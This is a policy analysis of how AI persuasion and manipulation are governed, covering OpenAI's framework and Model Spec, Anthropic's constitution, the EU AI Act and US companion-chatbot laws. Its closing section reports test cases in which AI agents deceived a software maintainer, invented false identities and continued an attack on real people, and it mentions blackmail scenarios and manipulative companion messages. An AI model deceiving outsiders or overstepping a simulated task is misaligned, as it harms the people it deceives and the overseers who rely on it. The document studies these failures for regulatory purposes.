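### OpenAI drops persuasion as a tracked risk

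OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in its first Preparedness Framework, published in late 2023, and rated each from low to critical. It removed persuasion in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI's new framework covers a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model tricked 50,000 people out of $10,000 each, the $500 million loss would be far below that standard.

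The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and has safeguards to support the ban. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even in the framework's lower tier, the research categories.

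Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. This change also matters for manipulation, because further training made models far more likely to attempt harmful persuasion in the *Emergent Persuasion* experiments.

OpenAI's decision can be defended, since the persuasive effects measured so far mostly fade and nobody has shown that they changed an election. But a ban on manipulation is no substitute for a capability threshold, which commits the company to measuring what a model could do if the ban failed. Nothing in OpenAI's current framework commits it to delay a release if a model becomes too persuasive.

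### The Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The document also ranks its rules, so developers and users can override many of the defaults but not a "root" rule.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. Some of the new text addresses habits that a model might learn from users' ratings. It warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that models should not tell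 people what they seem to want to hear. OpenAI had already promised in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) not to optimise replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It trains and tests them itself, and it is not obliged to act on any particular test result. But because the Spec is public, outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with it, as AISI did when it tested whether models disclose that they are AI.

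### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats manipulation as a matter of character. Claude may influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take that as a warning sign. This test is close to the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

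Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. A rule that only required true statements would allow this tactic, which is called paltering. A business that deploys Claude can't order it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or threats. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not because they feel compelled to.

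These rules apply to what Claude itself asserts. When a user wants help manipulating someone else, Claude is supposed to weigh the likely harm instead. It may write a report on scammers' tactics, but it shouldn't help anyone talk another person into self-harm. Cases between these two depend largely on judgement. The study of Claude's conversations found that the model sometimes gave users manipulative messages to send to romantic interests.

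The constitution doesn't set a level of persuasive ability above which Anthropic won't release a model. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, tests how Claude behaves, as it did with the blackmail scenarios, and decides for itself whether the results are good enough.

### A clingy companion app under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

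Suppose a companion app answers every goodnight with "You're leaving already? I'll be so lonely." An authority would first have to show that the app uses a subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" technique. The message isn't subliminal, because the user can read it. It may be deceptive because the software presumably isn't lonely, but many users know that. "Purposefully manipulative" fits best if the company designed the message to keep people talking.

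The company might reply that nobody designed the manipulation and that the model picked it up in training. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the prohibition can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues described the same two sources of unintended manipulation in 2023.

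The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't. A company memo about longer sessions could help prove the aim, but the effect is harder to prove. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a similar complaint kept people about 27 seconds longer than a polite goodbye did. The message affected their behaviour, but many of those who stayed were repeating that they had to go, so it is less clear that it impaired their ability to decide.

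Finally, the technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An extra 27 seconds of chat is not significant harm, but months of lost sleep, withdrawing from friends or spending the rent on the app might be. The authority would then have to show that the harm came from the guilt rather than from the loneliness that led the person to the app.

A second prohibition in Article 5 covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a particular technique, which makes a case involving a child easier to prove, but like the first prohibition, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

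So the app probably doesn't violate Article 5 in its dealings with most adults. An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, may be more useful. It prohibits businesses from using undue influence to distort an average consumer's decisions and doesn't require significant harm. Under the Commission's guidance, those decisions include continuing to use a service.

### The EU code of practice

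The AI Act also has rules for the developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. For the most capable models, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

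The code addresses manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, especially through long conversations or influence that people can't reasonably detect. Developers have to evaluate the model, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office before release. They normally also need independent evaluators. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations with fines since August 2026.

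OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google and Anthropic signed too, and xAI signed the safety chapter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses. Developers still choose their own thresholds, so two companies could get the same test result and reach different decisions.

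### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly required companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to protect users in a crisis.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Maine's chatbot disclosure law | September 2025 | Businesses must identify a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Reminders at least every three hours that the companion isn't human; a procedure for users who mention suicide |
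| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure if a reasonable person could be misled; a suicide procedure; break reminders every three hours for known minors |
| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure; a suicide procedure; a ban on "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors |

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. States can also use general consumer-protection law, as Kentucky did in January 2026 when it sued the companion app Character.AI over harm to children.

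The EU has a similar disclosure rule in Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make sure users are told that a chatbot is AI unless this is obvious. The experiments on labels suggest that such rules do little to reduce persuasion. These rules are also unlikely to help users of companion apps, who generally know they are talking to software but may still feel guilty about leaving.

Washington's law comes closest to addressing the clingy goodnight message. Among other techniques, it bans simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to end a conversation. An early draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

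### Proving harm or banning tactics

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation: process harm, which damages a person's ability to decide for herself, and outcome harm, such as lost money or poor health. Google DeepMind says its framework focuses on outcomes because it is about capabilities. Article 5 applies only when both the process and the outcome are bad, while Washington's law bans certain tactics whatever their results.

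The main argument for requiring harm is that manipulative tactics are common. Hotels warn on their websites that only two rooms are left, and charities make people feel guilty about hungry children. A general ban on false urgency and guilt would cover much ordinary advertising, or leave officials to choose whom to prosecute. The AI Act's preamble tries to avoid this by saying that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

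But harm to any one person is very hard to prove, because nobody can observe what that person would have done otherwise. Small harms can also add up even when each victim loses little. If an app used the clingy message in ten million goodbyes a day and each one kept the user 27 seconds longer, its users would lose 75,000 hours daily. An authority could argue that the users had suffered significant harm as a group, but it would have a much easier case if the app had led a single user into ruinous spending.

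A ban on specific tactics avoids that problem, since an inspector can look for banned messages in transcripts. It works less well when the tactic is subtle. Google DeepMind's automated judge was unreliable on borderline cases, so fines shouldn't depend on its judgments. A ban also doesn't stop an agent with a hidden aim. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, such an agent needed no special tactics to steer people. A company could therefore obey the ban and still steer its customers to bad choices.

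Narrow bans seem worthwhile for tactics that are easy to recognise and have little legitimate use, such as guilt-tripping a child who wants to log off. For adults, it may be more useful to regulate hidden aims. A law could require a chatbot to disclose that its operator has told it to favour certain products. This might help, because a card explaining a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced its influence in an experiment. Regulators could also demand the results of the randomised tests that many companies already run on their products. Those results would help show how a message affected users on average, without anyone having to prove its effect on a particular person.

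### People the rules leave out

Most of these rules protect a chatbot's users. Someone who receives a manipulative love letter written by a model is usually not a user, and disclosure laws don't require the sender to mention the model. If the letter is part of a fraud, ordinary criminal law applies to the sender. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no company can enforce a Model Spec or a constitution.

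The software maintainer an AI agent tried to deceive in the July 2026 UK test wasn't a user either. The state chatbot laws don't cover cases like his. Article 5 would be hard to apply because he refused the malicious code, though an authority could argue that harm had been likely.

The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that contacted a stranger when it was supposed to stay inside a simulated network doesn't fit that definition well. The exemption would be less relevant if the model was already on sale.

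Company rules cover this situation more directly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest even with people it doesn't work for, but Mythos 5 invented false identities anyway. OpenAI's new Spec has a root rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra's belief that the responses in AISI's tests were fabricated would not excuse an attack.

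Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since an action's direct effects matter too. He also notes that OpenAI moved a related rule, on controlling and reporting side effects, from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. It also would not be enough for a model to believe that the people it deals with are real, since Mythos 5 continued the attack in AISI's reruns even when the researchers had told it that the people were real.
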